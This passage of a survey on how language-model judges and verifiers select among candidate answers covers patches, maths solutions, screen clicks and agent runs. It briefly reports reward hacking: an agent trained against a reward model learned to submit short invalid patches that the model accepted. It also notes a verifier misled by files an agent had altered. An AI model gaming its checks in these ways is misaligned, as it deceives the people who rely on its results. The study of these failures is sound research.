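SWR-32B's results kept improving up to eight patches, while R2E-Gym-Verifier-14B levelled off at about five. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated test report, which makes the model reason about what the code does before it gives a verdict.

But the prompts in the paper's appendix show that SWR-32B also receives the hidden tests and the reference patch. It isn't a blind judge, so its 68.2% is not comparable with the selection results for GPT-5.4 nano. The paper doesn't test SWR-32B without this material, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the simulated report and how much from seeing the tests and patch. A developer with a new issue would have neither. *SWE-Master* (2026) selects patches with the same system and confirms that the system reads the test cases used in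 the evaluation, so the same reservation applies to its results.

Even when given the answer, SWR-32B was an imperfect substitute for running the tests. In a separate evaluation, it judged 75.4% of patches correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 77% of the patches that passed the tests and about 27% of those that failed.

Sun and colleagues had also used SWR-32B as the reward model when training the agent that wrote the patches. Such training can teach an agent to produce patches that the reward model wrongly accepts. In a comparison run with a version of the reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model marked as correct. The main run did not show this problem, but a selector not used in the training would give a cleaner test.

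### How far to trust the hidden tests

All the SWE-bench results above count a solution as correct if it passes the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reasons to doubt those tests. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

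In 35.5% of the tasks examined, the tests required details of a specific implementation. One task is to write a tool that reads Python type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not named in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was missing from the task description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

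This complicates the finding that 89% of the remaining GPT-5.4 nano failures had no correct patch, because they strictly had no patch that passed the tests. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the tasks on which all eight patches failed make up 21%. The two groups probably overlap, since OpenAI looked at tasks that a model had trouble solving, but nobody has published the overlap. Some failures that seem to show a limit on generation may therefore be caused by the tests.

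Like other faulty answer keys, such tests can also widen the gap, because a judge that sees only the issue cannot tell that a patch must use the name get_annotation to pass.

A model can pass such a test if it has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. It also correctly identified the parameter as part of a later version of the software. A judge that had memorised the same material could also recognise the passing patch, which would narrow the gap on this benchmark without making the judge better on new code.

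The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the original suites missed, and tests designed to catch patches that look right but aren't. Leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.80% to 62.20%.

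Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, notes that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but the number of rejected patches still depends on whether the remaining tests are fair.

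When the hidden tests accept a faulty patch, a judge that correctly rejects it can be marked wrong. The gap in the main GPT-5.4 nano experiment was only 13 tasks, so grading errors on a few tasks could change it noticeably.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than many projects apply. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the patches. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. But even a selector that always found a passing patch would often return one that the project would not accept without changes.

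Newer benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers found more faults than the automated review did. The largest difference was over tests that are too lenient, which the human reviewers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the automated review in 4.1%.

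## Tasks with no checker at the moment of choice

A programmer can run at least a few tests before choosing a patch, but most mathematics questions, clicks on a screen, customer-service requests and requests for advice come with no comparable check. The selector can still compare the candidates with each other, though how useful this is depends on the form of the answers. It can count how many candidates give the same number or measure the distance between two clicks, but it can't do either with essays.

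### Short mathematical answers

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested selection on 500 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, 4 and 5. Qwen2.5-3B generated eight solutions to each problem, and Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the next generation, compared them in pairs.

| k = 8 | MATH levels 4–5 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.8% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% |
| Pairwise judge | 71.2% |
| Oracle (coverage) | 75.0% |
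| Raw gap in points | 3.8 |
| Recovery over a random candidate | 85% |

The gap is far smaller than in the 2024 MATH experiment, but the pools were also much smaller. On GSM-Plus, the same judge's recovery, reported earlier as 77%, stayed between 77% and 80% as the pools grew from two candidates to eight, while the raw gap widened from 3.4 to 8.1 points.

When the judge compared a correct MATH solution with a wrong one and preferred one of them, it picked the correct one 98% of the time. But it used about 331,000 tokens per problem, while the generator used about 7,000 to write eight solutions. With the judge's tokens, the generator could have written almost 400 solutions. A vote over that many might have done better than 58.6%, although the accuracy of voting often levels off early.

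Hu reached the opposite conclusion about language-model judges. In each of three rounds, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated five solutions to each of 250 level 5 problems, for 750 pools in total. Hu compared three selectors against majority vote.

| Selector | Change in points | 95% interval | Wrong votes corrected | Correct votes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping equivalent answers | +4.67 | 2.93 to 6.40 | 39 | 4 |
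| LLM from the same family | −3.20 | −5.20 to −1.20 | 17 | 41 |
| Smaller LLM from another family | −1.87 | −3.73 to 0.00 | 20 | 34 |

The most successful selector was a program that grouped mathematically equal final answers and picked from the strongest group, without judging the solutions. Ordinary majority voting only cleans up the text of the answers before counting, so it can miss equivalent ones. If five candidates answer (x + 1)², x² + 2x + 1, 1 + 2x + x², 4x and 4x, a vote on the text returns 4x with two votes. Grouping equal answers first returns (x + 1)² with three. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which takes votes across several models, also groups mathematical answers by symbolic equality.

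This gain came from better counting, so it is not evidence that checking a solution against the problem helps. Hu also tested a checker that does check solutions against the problem, and graded it with a separate set of labels. The checker got 419 of 750 answers right, and majority vote got 420.

### Why the two studies disagree about judges

Imperfect grouping of answers can't explain the whole difference between majority vote and the judge. If better grouping also added 4.67 points to majority vote in the first experiment, the vote would reach 63.3%, still well below the judge's 71.2%.

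The judge's strength relative to the generator is a more likely explanation. The successful judge came from a newer generation than the models whose work it compared, whereas Hu's judges were either from the generator's own family or smaller than the generator.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested this explanation directly. They drew four solutions per problem from small open models, then changed the checker while keeping the solutions, prompt and decision rule fixed. The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or a single stronger model. It saw one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and had to list the facts and conditions that each solution relied on. If it approved none of them, they used the majority answer. They also tested the stronger model when it reasoned freely instead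 of filling in a list.

| Change from majority vote, in points | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks its own solutions | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stronger model, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Stronger model, free-form check | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Oracle | about +6 | about +12 | about +18 |

Changing the form of the check affected how large the gain was, but only changing the checker turned a loss into a gain. The test set partly favours the stronger model, because it includes altered problems that the researchers kept only if that model solved them. On the original problems alone, the stronger model's structured check still produced gains of 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

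Agrawal and colleagues also give a condition for overruling a vote. Let ρ(v) be the odds that an answer with v votes is correct, and let Λ be the factor by which the checker's verdict multiplies those odds, which is the earlier t/f when it accepts a solution. Preferring an answer with v₁ votes to a majority answer with v₂ votes pays only if

Λ > ρ(v₂) / ρ(v₁)

Suppose answers with three of the four votes are right 80% of the time and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time. Their odds are 4 and ¼, so Λ must exceed 16. A checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a Λ of 3. Its verdicts are informative, but letting it overrule these votes would lower accuracy. Models that checked their own work were especially lenient. They judged their solutions sound about ten times as often as the independent checker did.

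The two original studies also differ in how their judges selected answers and in the strength of their generators. In one, a judge compared all 28 pairs of solutions in both orders, while Hu's judges picked a candidate from the pool. Hu's generator was also much stronger. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues applied their method to five candidates from that generator, accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning rose only slightly, from 82.5% to 83.5% on SocialIQA and from 86.2% to 86.3% on AlphaNLI. Majority vote reached 83.1% on SocialIQA and 87.0% on AlphaNLI. Their good results in mathematics may therefore depend on weak generators. The five candidates may also have agreed too often for selection to matter, as candidates did on GPQA-Diamond.

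Having the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, solve the MATH problems itself would be a useful control. If it answers more than 71.2% correctly, the Qwen2.5 candidates are unnecessary.

### Clicks on a screen

An AI agent that operates a computer has to turn an instruction into a click at particular coordinates. A click is correct if it lands inside the target's rectangle. Two attempts rarely hit the same pixel, so counting identical answers doesn't work, but a program can calculate how far apart the clicks are.

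Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, tested four models on 500 items from each of five benchmarks. Each model made one greedy click and eight sampled clicks at a temperature of 0.7. The selector returned the medoid, which is the sampled click pᵢ with the smallest total distance to the others:

Σⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

An oracle choosing among the eight clicks was 5.1 to 11.0 points more accurate than the greedy click, depending on the model. Choosing the medoid changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

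The eight clicks included both hits and misses in 23.1% of the 10,000 combinations of model and item. This share ranged from 9.2% for MAI-UI-8B, a model specialised in screen interfaces, to 32.6% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B. When the greedy click missed but at least one sampled click hit, often only one or two of the eight were hits. The medoid usually lies in the largest cluster, so, like a majority vote, it usually fails when the most common answer is wrong. If six clicks land on "Save" and two on "Save as", the medoid will be on "Save" even when the user wanted a copy.

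The medoid uses only the coordinates, so it is not a judge. A model that looked at the screenshot again and compared the clicked buttons might close part of the gap. These results therefore don't show that judges are weak at this task.

Guessing may also account for some of the coverage. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 4–6% when they removed the information that identified the target, so blind guesses rarely succeed. But a model that has narrowed the choice to two buttons can cover the right one by guessing between them across samples.

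### Agents that work over many steps

An agent that books a flight or repairs a phone connection leaves a record of its actions and a changed database or device. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that such records are long, varied and hard to compare by majority vote or confidence.

A judge may also give competing runs nearly the same score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a judge's scores for 180 runs on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works by typing commands. Every task had both successful and failed runs. The median gap between competing runs' scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. A gap this small can still favour the right run, but a little noise is enough to reverse it.

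*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of choosing one run and finds that all three score below coverage. With GPT-5 as the judge, a gap appeared even at k = 1 because the judge sometimes rejected a correct run. Coverage and judge-selected accuracy are equal at k = 1 only if the selector has to return a candidate.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman et al., 2026) studies agents with at most two attempts per task. The agent's own model read the public rules of its environment and wrote a fixed set of judges, usually one to three. After an attempt, the judges examined the agent's actions and the resulting state of the environment. If the attempt failed, the agent received feedback and tried once more. A second attempt that passed replaced the first. If both failed, the second replaced the first only if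 its score was higher by a margin of 0.30.

They tested GPT-5.5 on three customer-service environments from tau2-bench and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The table shows averages over five runs. Before these runs, they used ten labelled tasks per environment to check whether the judges' settings needed adjusting.

| Environment | First attempt | Chosen attempt | Better attempt (oracle) | Gap in points | Recovery over the first attempt | Failed attempts that the judges passed |
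|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 2.0 | 43% | 39% |
| Retail | 83.2% | 84.2% | 88.5% | 4.3 | 19% | 53% |
| Telecom | 75.0% | 79.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 | 50% | 13% |
| AppWorld | 89.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 0.3 | 83% | 29% |

These gaps probably understate how much the judges' mistakes reduce accuracy. In ordinary repeated sampling, every task gets the same number of attempts. Here the agent tried again only if the judges rejected its first attempt. If they wrongly accepted a failed first attempt, the agent got no second attempt, so the task counts as unsolved for the oracle too and adds nothing to the gap. This matters most in retail, where the judges accepted more than half of the failed attempts. The second attempts also benefited from feedback, so they were not independent samples.

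A single run with Claude Opus 4.8 on the telecom tasks had a much larger gap. The chosen attempts solved 73.7% of the tasks, 18.4 points fewer than the better attempts would have. On average, the judges scored successful attempts 0.01 lower than failed ones, so the scores didn't help pick the better attempts. The same model wrote the judges, did the tasks and graded the results, which Asgari and colleagues list as a limitation. But GPT-5.5 also judged its own work, and its scores separated good telecom attempts from bad ones fairly well.

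### Questions answered in a few words

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from more than one article. The answers are short, but counting matching answers is less reliable here than with numeric answers, because two candidates can name the same person or place differently.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference after minor clean-up of the text.

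| Selector | Correct out of 30 | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 4 (13.3%) | 46 (15.33%) |
| Majority vote | 6 (20.0%) | 46 (15.33%) |
| Judge | 3 (10.0%) | 47 (15.67%) |

The paper calls the judge actively harmful on the set of 30 questions, but its ten-point deficit against majority vote is only three questions. Suppose the vote was right and the judge wrong on three questions, and the two scored the same on every other question. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 25% of the time. On the set of 300, the judge got one more question right than the vote. One trained model wrote all four candidate answers in the small test, while four differently trained versions wrote them in the large one. Together, the results are not good evidence that the judge helps or harms. The comparison also lacks a coverage figure, so it doesn't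 show how large the gap between coverage and the judge's accuracy was.

A program can partly check an answer by searching for it in the articles supplied with the question. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tried a rule that let the judge overrule the vote only if the judge's choice appeared word for word in the articles and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly written answer that did. With this rule, the same judge got 8 of the 30 questions and 52 of the 300 right. Some of the gain may come from the new answers, which weren't in the original pool for a selector to pick. The search can't confirm that an answer is correct, because the articles contain many names that don't answer the question.

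### Writing and advice

Essays and advice are not simply correct or incorrect, so coverage needs a new definition. Researchers can set a quality threshold and count the prompts with at least one response that reaches it. They can also use a graded reference to give each response a quality score. The oracle then picks the highest-scoring response, and the gap is the average difference in quality between its choice and the judge's. Landesberg used graded labels in the Chatbot Arena study.

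Landesberg gives the example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle picks the best one. A judge that gives all four the same score picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average, which leaves a graded gap of about 0.16. With a threshold, the size of the gap depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
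| 0.65 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 25% | 75 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The responses and the judge are the same in every row, so researchers should fix the threshold before they see the results. Averaging the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the graded gap. This avoids choosing a threshold, but it assumes that a step from 0.2 to 0.3 matters as much as a step from 0.8 to 0.9.

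Preliminary results from Sunkaraneni and colleagues show a similar effect on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow detailed instructions. They graded responses to the same 220 prompts by a loose and a strict standard, with five candidates per prompt. By the loose standard, selection raised success from 29.1% to 31.4%, closing 14% of the gap to the coverage of 45.5%. By the strict standard, selection left success unchanged at 22.3%, while coverage was 37.3%.

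For advice, a rubric can provide the graded reference. In their study of medical and scientific questions, Zhang and colleagues used a list of weighted criteria for each question. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 when a response meets it and 0 otherwise, the response's score is

Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0)

A rubric can give faults negative weights. Suppose one for a question about headaches awards 5 points for listing the warning signs and 3 for suggesting a suitable remedy, and deducts 4 for a wrong dose. A response that lists the warning signs but gives a wrong dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. A reader who considers a wrong dose unforgivable would choose different weights and might rank the candidates differently.

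A reward model's choice is a weaker substitute for a reference. *ModeX* (2026), which selects summaries and other text without a judge, uses a reward model's pick from 16 candidates as its gold standard. This comparison shows how a method that needs less compute performs relative to the reward model, but it doesn't measure the coverage-selection gap, because the reward model may also have missed the best candidate.

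When people disagree about quality, part of the gap may come from their disagreement rather than from the judge. Suppose ten readers each mark which of three responses they would accept. Six accept response A, five accept B and two accept C, and every reader accepts at least one. Coverage measured separately for each reader is 100%, but no single response satisfies more than 60% of them. If the judge picks C, it satisfies 20%, which leaves a gap of 80 points. A better judge could remove 40 of those points by picking A. The other 40 come from disagreement among the readers and will remain unless the judge can choose separately for each reader.

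Larger pools can increase the share of the gap that comes from disagreement among readers, because they are more likely to contain a response that suits each reader. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the readers' ratings of each response before looking for the best one. The gap then measures how well the judge chooses for the group as a whole, and a response that everyone finds tolerable may beat one that half of the readers love.

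Comparing the judge with human readers makes such a gap easier to interpret. Researchers can have one reader pick a response from each pool, score those picks with another reader's ratings, and score the judge's picks the same way. If readers picking for each other recover 40% of the possible gain and the judge recovers 38%, the judge chooses for someone else about as well as a person does. If the judge recovers only 10%, it is missing qualities that the readers agree on.

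## Changing the judge to close the gap

Once tests on a fixed pool show that the judge is the limit, the right change depends on why it fails. A finer score helps only if the judge has enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones, and extra information helps only if the scores are fine enough to reflect it.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Ties for the top score become more common as pools grow. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how this affects selection on GSM-Plus by drawing smaller pools from the same eight saved answers to each problem. Qwen3-1.7B was the judge throughout, either scoring answers separately or comparing them in pairs.

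| k | Coverage | Separate scores | Pools with a tied top score | Recovery, separate scores | Pairwise comparison | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 54% | 60.2% | 77% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 61.2% | 80.4% | 47% | 69.7% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 62.8% | 92.6% | 40% | 75.5% | 77% |

Going from four candidates to eight raised coverage by 8.6 points. Judge-selected accuracy rose by 5.8 points with pairwise comparison, but by only 1.6 with separate scoring. Both methods used the same model and candidates, so the judge could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

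The extra accuracy requires many more calls. Scoring eight candidates takes 8 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Skipping the second order would halve the number of calls, but the two orders gave the same result only 85% of the time on GSM-Plus, and 74% of the time when Qwen3.6-27B compared software patches.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a cheaper tournament. It arranges N candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so every candidate appears once in each position. The m candidates with the best results become pivots, and the judge compares every candidate with the pivots only. The total number of comparisons is

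N + m(N − m) + m(m − 1)/2

With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. The reduction grows with the number of candidates, but a good candidate that does badly against its two neighbours gets fewer chances to recover.

Comparison doesn't always beat scoring. On Chatbot Arena, it improved Landesberg's results on pairs of responses but not on sets of four.

### Finer scores and separate criteria

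A judge can also avoid ties without a full round of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* does this with the probability-weighted average scores described earlier. Suppose a judge gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Using the most likely score would tie them at 4, but the averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first candidate ranks higher.

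The paper illustrates the effect with two runs on a database task from Terminal-Bench, one successful and one not. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same pair 100 times.

| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher | Correct, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Average score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

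Finer scoring removed the 88 ties but resolved some of them wrongly. It still led to fewer wrong choices than breaking the ties at random, which would have produced about 44.

This pair is a favourable example. Across a sample of Terminal-Bench runs, going from the coarsest scale to one with 20 levels raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Splitting the judgment into three criteria had a similar effect. The judge separately assessed whether a run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

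The full method combines 20 score levels, eight repeated evaluations and all three criteria. It chose among five runs by GPT-5.5 on each Terminal-Bench task. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time and the chosen run 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%. Recovery was therefore 38%, leaving a gap of 5.6 points. Finer scores preserve more of the information in a judge's evaluations, but here those evaluations were often wrong or too weak to settle the choice.

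### Combining many weak judges

Different judges may catch different errors, but a plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces Weaver, which weights judges by their estimated accuracy. The paper's main experiment uses 33 reward models and prompted language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On a single benchmark, individual judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

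With plenty of labelled answers, ordinary statistical methods can learn good weights. On average, such weights improved selection by 7.8 points over a plain average of the same judges. When the researchers fitted them to only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20%. Weaver needs fewer labels because it estimates most of what it needs from how often the judges agree:

1. It rescales each judge's scores and uses a threshold to turn them into accept-or-reject verdicts.
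2. It drops judges that accept or reject almost everything, unless the share of correct candidates makes such behaviour plausible.
3. It estimates how often each remaining judge accepts correct and wrong candidates.
4. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each candidate is correct, and returns the candidate with the highest one.

A small labelled set provides the overall share of correct candidates, π, and helps set the thresholds. The third step relies on an assumption that judges err independently once the correctness of a candidate is fixed. Let judge i accept correct candidates at rate tᵢ and wrong ones at rate fᵢ. Under the assumption,

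P(i and j accept) − P(i accepts) P(j accepts) = π(1 − π)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ)

The left side measures how much more often two judges accept the same candidate than unrelated judges would, and everything in it can be counted without labels.

Suppose half the candidates are correct, and judges A, B and C each accept half of them. Unrelated judges would both accept 25% of candidates. If A and B both accept 37%, A and C 33%, and B and C 31%, the equations have this solution:

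| Judge | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

The overlaps would be the same if all three judges had these rates reversed and preferred wrong candidates, so Weaver must also assume that most judges are better than chance. With more than three judges, it estimates the rates that best fit all the pairs at once.

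To combine verdicts, Weaver multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by tᵢ/fᵢ for each acceptance and by (1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ) for each rejection. If only A accepts a candidate, its odds change by a factor of 9 × ¼ × 3/7, or 0.96. If B and C accept it and A rejects it, the factor is 1.04. A plain vote would rank the second candidate clearly higher, but Weaver scores the two almost equally because A is much more reliable than B or C.

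### How much Weaver narrowed the gap

Llama-3.3-70B generated 100 answers to each question. The table compares the raw gaps, in percentage points, that three selectors left on the same benchmarks, all of which are multiple-choice except MATH-500.

| Benchmark | Coverage | Gap, majority vote | Gap, plain average | Gap, Weaver | Weaver's recovery over the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6% | 15.6 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 75% |
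| GPQA-Diamond | 81.0% | 33.6 | 39.7 | 8.9 | 77% |
| MMLU College | 96.0% | 11.9 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 92% |
| MMLU-Pro | 92.0% | 17.6 | 20.6 | 1.8 | 92% |

On average, majority vote left a gap of 19.7 points, and Weaver left a gap of 4.3. An unweighted average of the judges did worse than majority vote on three of the four benchmarks, so adding judges this way can be worse than using none.

The plain average used only ten reward models, chosen for their rank on RewardBench, so comparing it with Weaver is not quite fair. When both methods used the same judges, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from the choice of judges as well as from the weights.

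Dropping uninformative judges was especially important on GPQA-Diamond. Weaver scored 52.0% there with all the judges, less than five points above majority vote, and 72.7% after dropping those that accepted or rejected nearly everything. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, however, dropping only the judges that rejected nearly everything worked better. Because the results depend on which judges are dropped, anyone using the method on a new task needs some labelled problems to check that choice.

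In the paper's tests, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% when the researchers used labels for 1% of the data, and 87.5% when they used labels for 5%. Using labels for all the data did not improve accuracy further.

Weaver also discards information when it reduces scores to accept-or-reject verdicts. In a separate test with labelled data, a statistical model that used the original scores was 4.1 points more accurate on MATH-500 and 3.8 points more accurate on GPQA than one that used only the verdicts. The original scores are therefore more useful than verdicts when there are enough labels to learn how to interpret them.

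### When judges share errors

Weaver's weakest point is its assumption that judges make errors independently. If two judges make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and the extra agreement raises Weaver's estimate of how accurate they are.

In an extreme case, the best judge, A, loses most of its weight to two copies of the worst, C. Suppose an exact copy of C replaces B in the example. Each copy still overlaps with A on 33% of candidates, but the two copies accept exactly the same 50%. The equations then imply that both copies are perfect and that A accepts 66% of correct candidates and 34% of wrong ones.

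Real judges share errors, though they are not exact copies and a large collection limits the influence of any one pair. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Weaver's results also suggest some redundancy. Adding judges one at a time, starting with the best, improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best judge alone, but later additions helped less. The paper attributes the smaller gains to biases that judges share on hard examples.

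The paper reports weaker statistical links between judges after converting their scores to verdicts and dropping poor judges. This is encouraging but doesn't establish independence, which requires the judges' verdicts to be unrelated among the correct candidates and, separately, among the wrong ones.

Differences in difficulty can also make judges' errors coincide, because most judges do worse on hard questions. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers sorted questions by difficulty and adjusted Weaver for each group. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.8%. They sorted the questions using the answer key, so a selector without the key might gain less. With the larger models, the best settings raised accuracy by only one point.

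Weaver can still select well when its assumption is false, because shared errors may distort its probabilities without changing the order of the candidates.

### Replacing the ensemble with a small model

Running dozens of large judges on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Weaver also has a smaller version. This model has about 400 million parameters and is trained to predict Weaver's probability from a question and an answer. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

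For one question with 100 answers, the paper reports 35.35 exaFLOPs of compute with the full ensemble and 1.01 with the small model (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). This is a reduction of about 97%, but the abstract gives 99.97%. The two percentages are consistent if the 99.97% figure excludes the compute used to generate the answers, to which the small model adds only 0.57%.

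The researchers trained the small model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. If they split GPQA-Diamond by question, the test covered only about 40 questions. The training and test data also came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the small model would work on a different kind of question. The small model can also learn errors that the large judges have in common.

### Gathering evidence

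More opinions don't help if all the judges are missing the same information. Giving one model access to the repository improved its choices among software patches because it supplied information the model had lacked. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* goes further by letting the judge run its own checks on the files and programs an agent leaves behind.

The system divides the judging among several language-model roles. One reads the task and lists the conditions a correct result must meet, without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't influence them. Another looks for missing or excessive conditions. The remaining roles propose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then assigns one of five verdicts, from verified to refuted. A check that crashes or can't run never counts in the agent's favour.

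The researchers tested this on saved runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five runs for each of 89 tasks. On 36 tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, so the result depended on which run the judge chose.

| Selector | Successes on the 36 mixed tasks | Successes on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
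| *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Oracle | 36 | 86 |

With the same model as judge, gathering evidence halved the gap from 12 tasks to six. If the new system won on six tasks and lost on none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Any losses would weaken the evidence of an improvement. The new system beats the older method's published result by only about two tasks.

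The scoring rule also favours the new system. It counts a task as a success if any of the runs tied for the top rank succeeded. If all five runs received the same verdict and only one had succeeded, the system would get full credit, whereas a random pick would succeed 20% of the time. Ties are more likely with only five possible verdicts than with continuous scores.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* criticises the older method because its competing scores differ only slightly, as described earlier. Of that method's 180 scores for runs on the mixed tasks, 139 (77%) were between 0.45 and 0.55.

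Part of this clustering may come from the formula, however. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* first gives each run a reward R between 0 and 1. It then converts the difference between two rewards into a preference:

1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

Because the difference can't exceed 1, the preference lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A difference of 0.2, or about four steps on a 20-level scale, gives a preference of only 0.55. If the plotted scores are averages of these preferences, they will be close to 0.5 even when the judge's ratings clearly differ. Stretching the scale would spread them out without changing any choice based on a single pair. The 12 of 36 tasks that the method missed are better evidence for the criticism.

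The new system's six failures show that evidence can mislead too. On two tasks, it verified a failed run because it relied on files that the agent had changed. On another two, it rejected the only successful run because it read a requirement too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

In one case the evidence exposed a fault in the benchmark. A task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The judge found an input on which one candidate program returned a wrong eigenvector, but the program passed the benchmark's tests, which used only a few ordinary random matrices.

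Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, also found that direct checks contributed more than opinions. Their system removes candidates that fail strict checks, such as whether code compiles or a cited document exists, then ranks the rest by a weighted mix of softer scores. Combining strict checks with a comparison of candidates raised a measure of code safety by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was close to zero or slightly negative where the first candidate was already strong.

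Choosing separate weights for each task did not measurably improve on equal weights. After the strict checks, the remaining candidates' softer scores were too close for different weights to change the winner. This doesn't contradict Weaver's results, because Weaver weights judges whose accuracy varies widely. Together, these results suggest that weighting is useful when the judges differ in accuracy and disagree about which candidate is best.

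### Scoring candidates together

A judge that scores candidates separately can't use information about how they relate to each other. Majority vote uses a little of this information by counting matching answers, but it ignores the reasoning. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to use both the matching answers and the reasoning.

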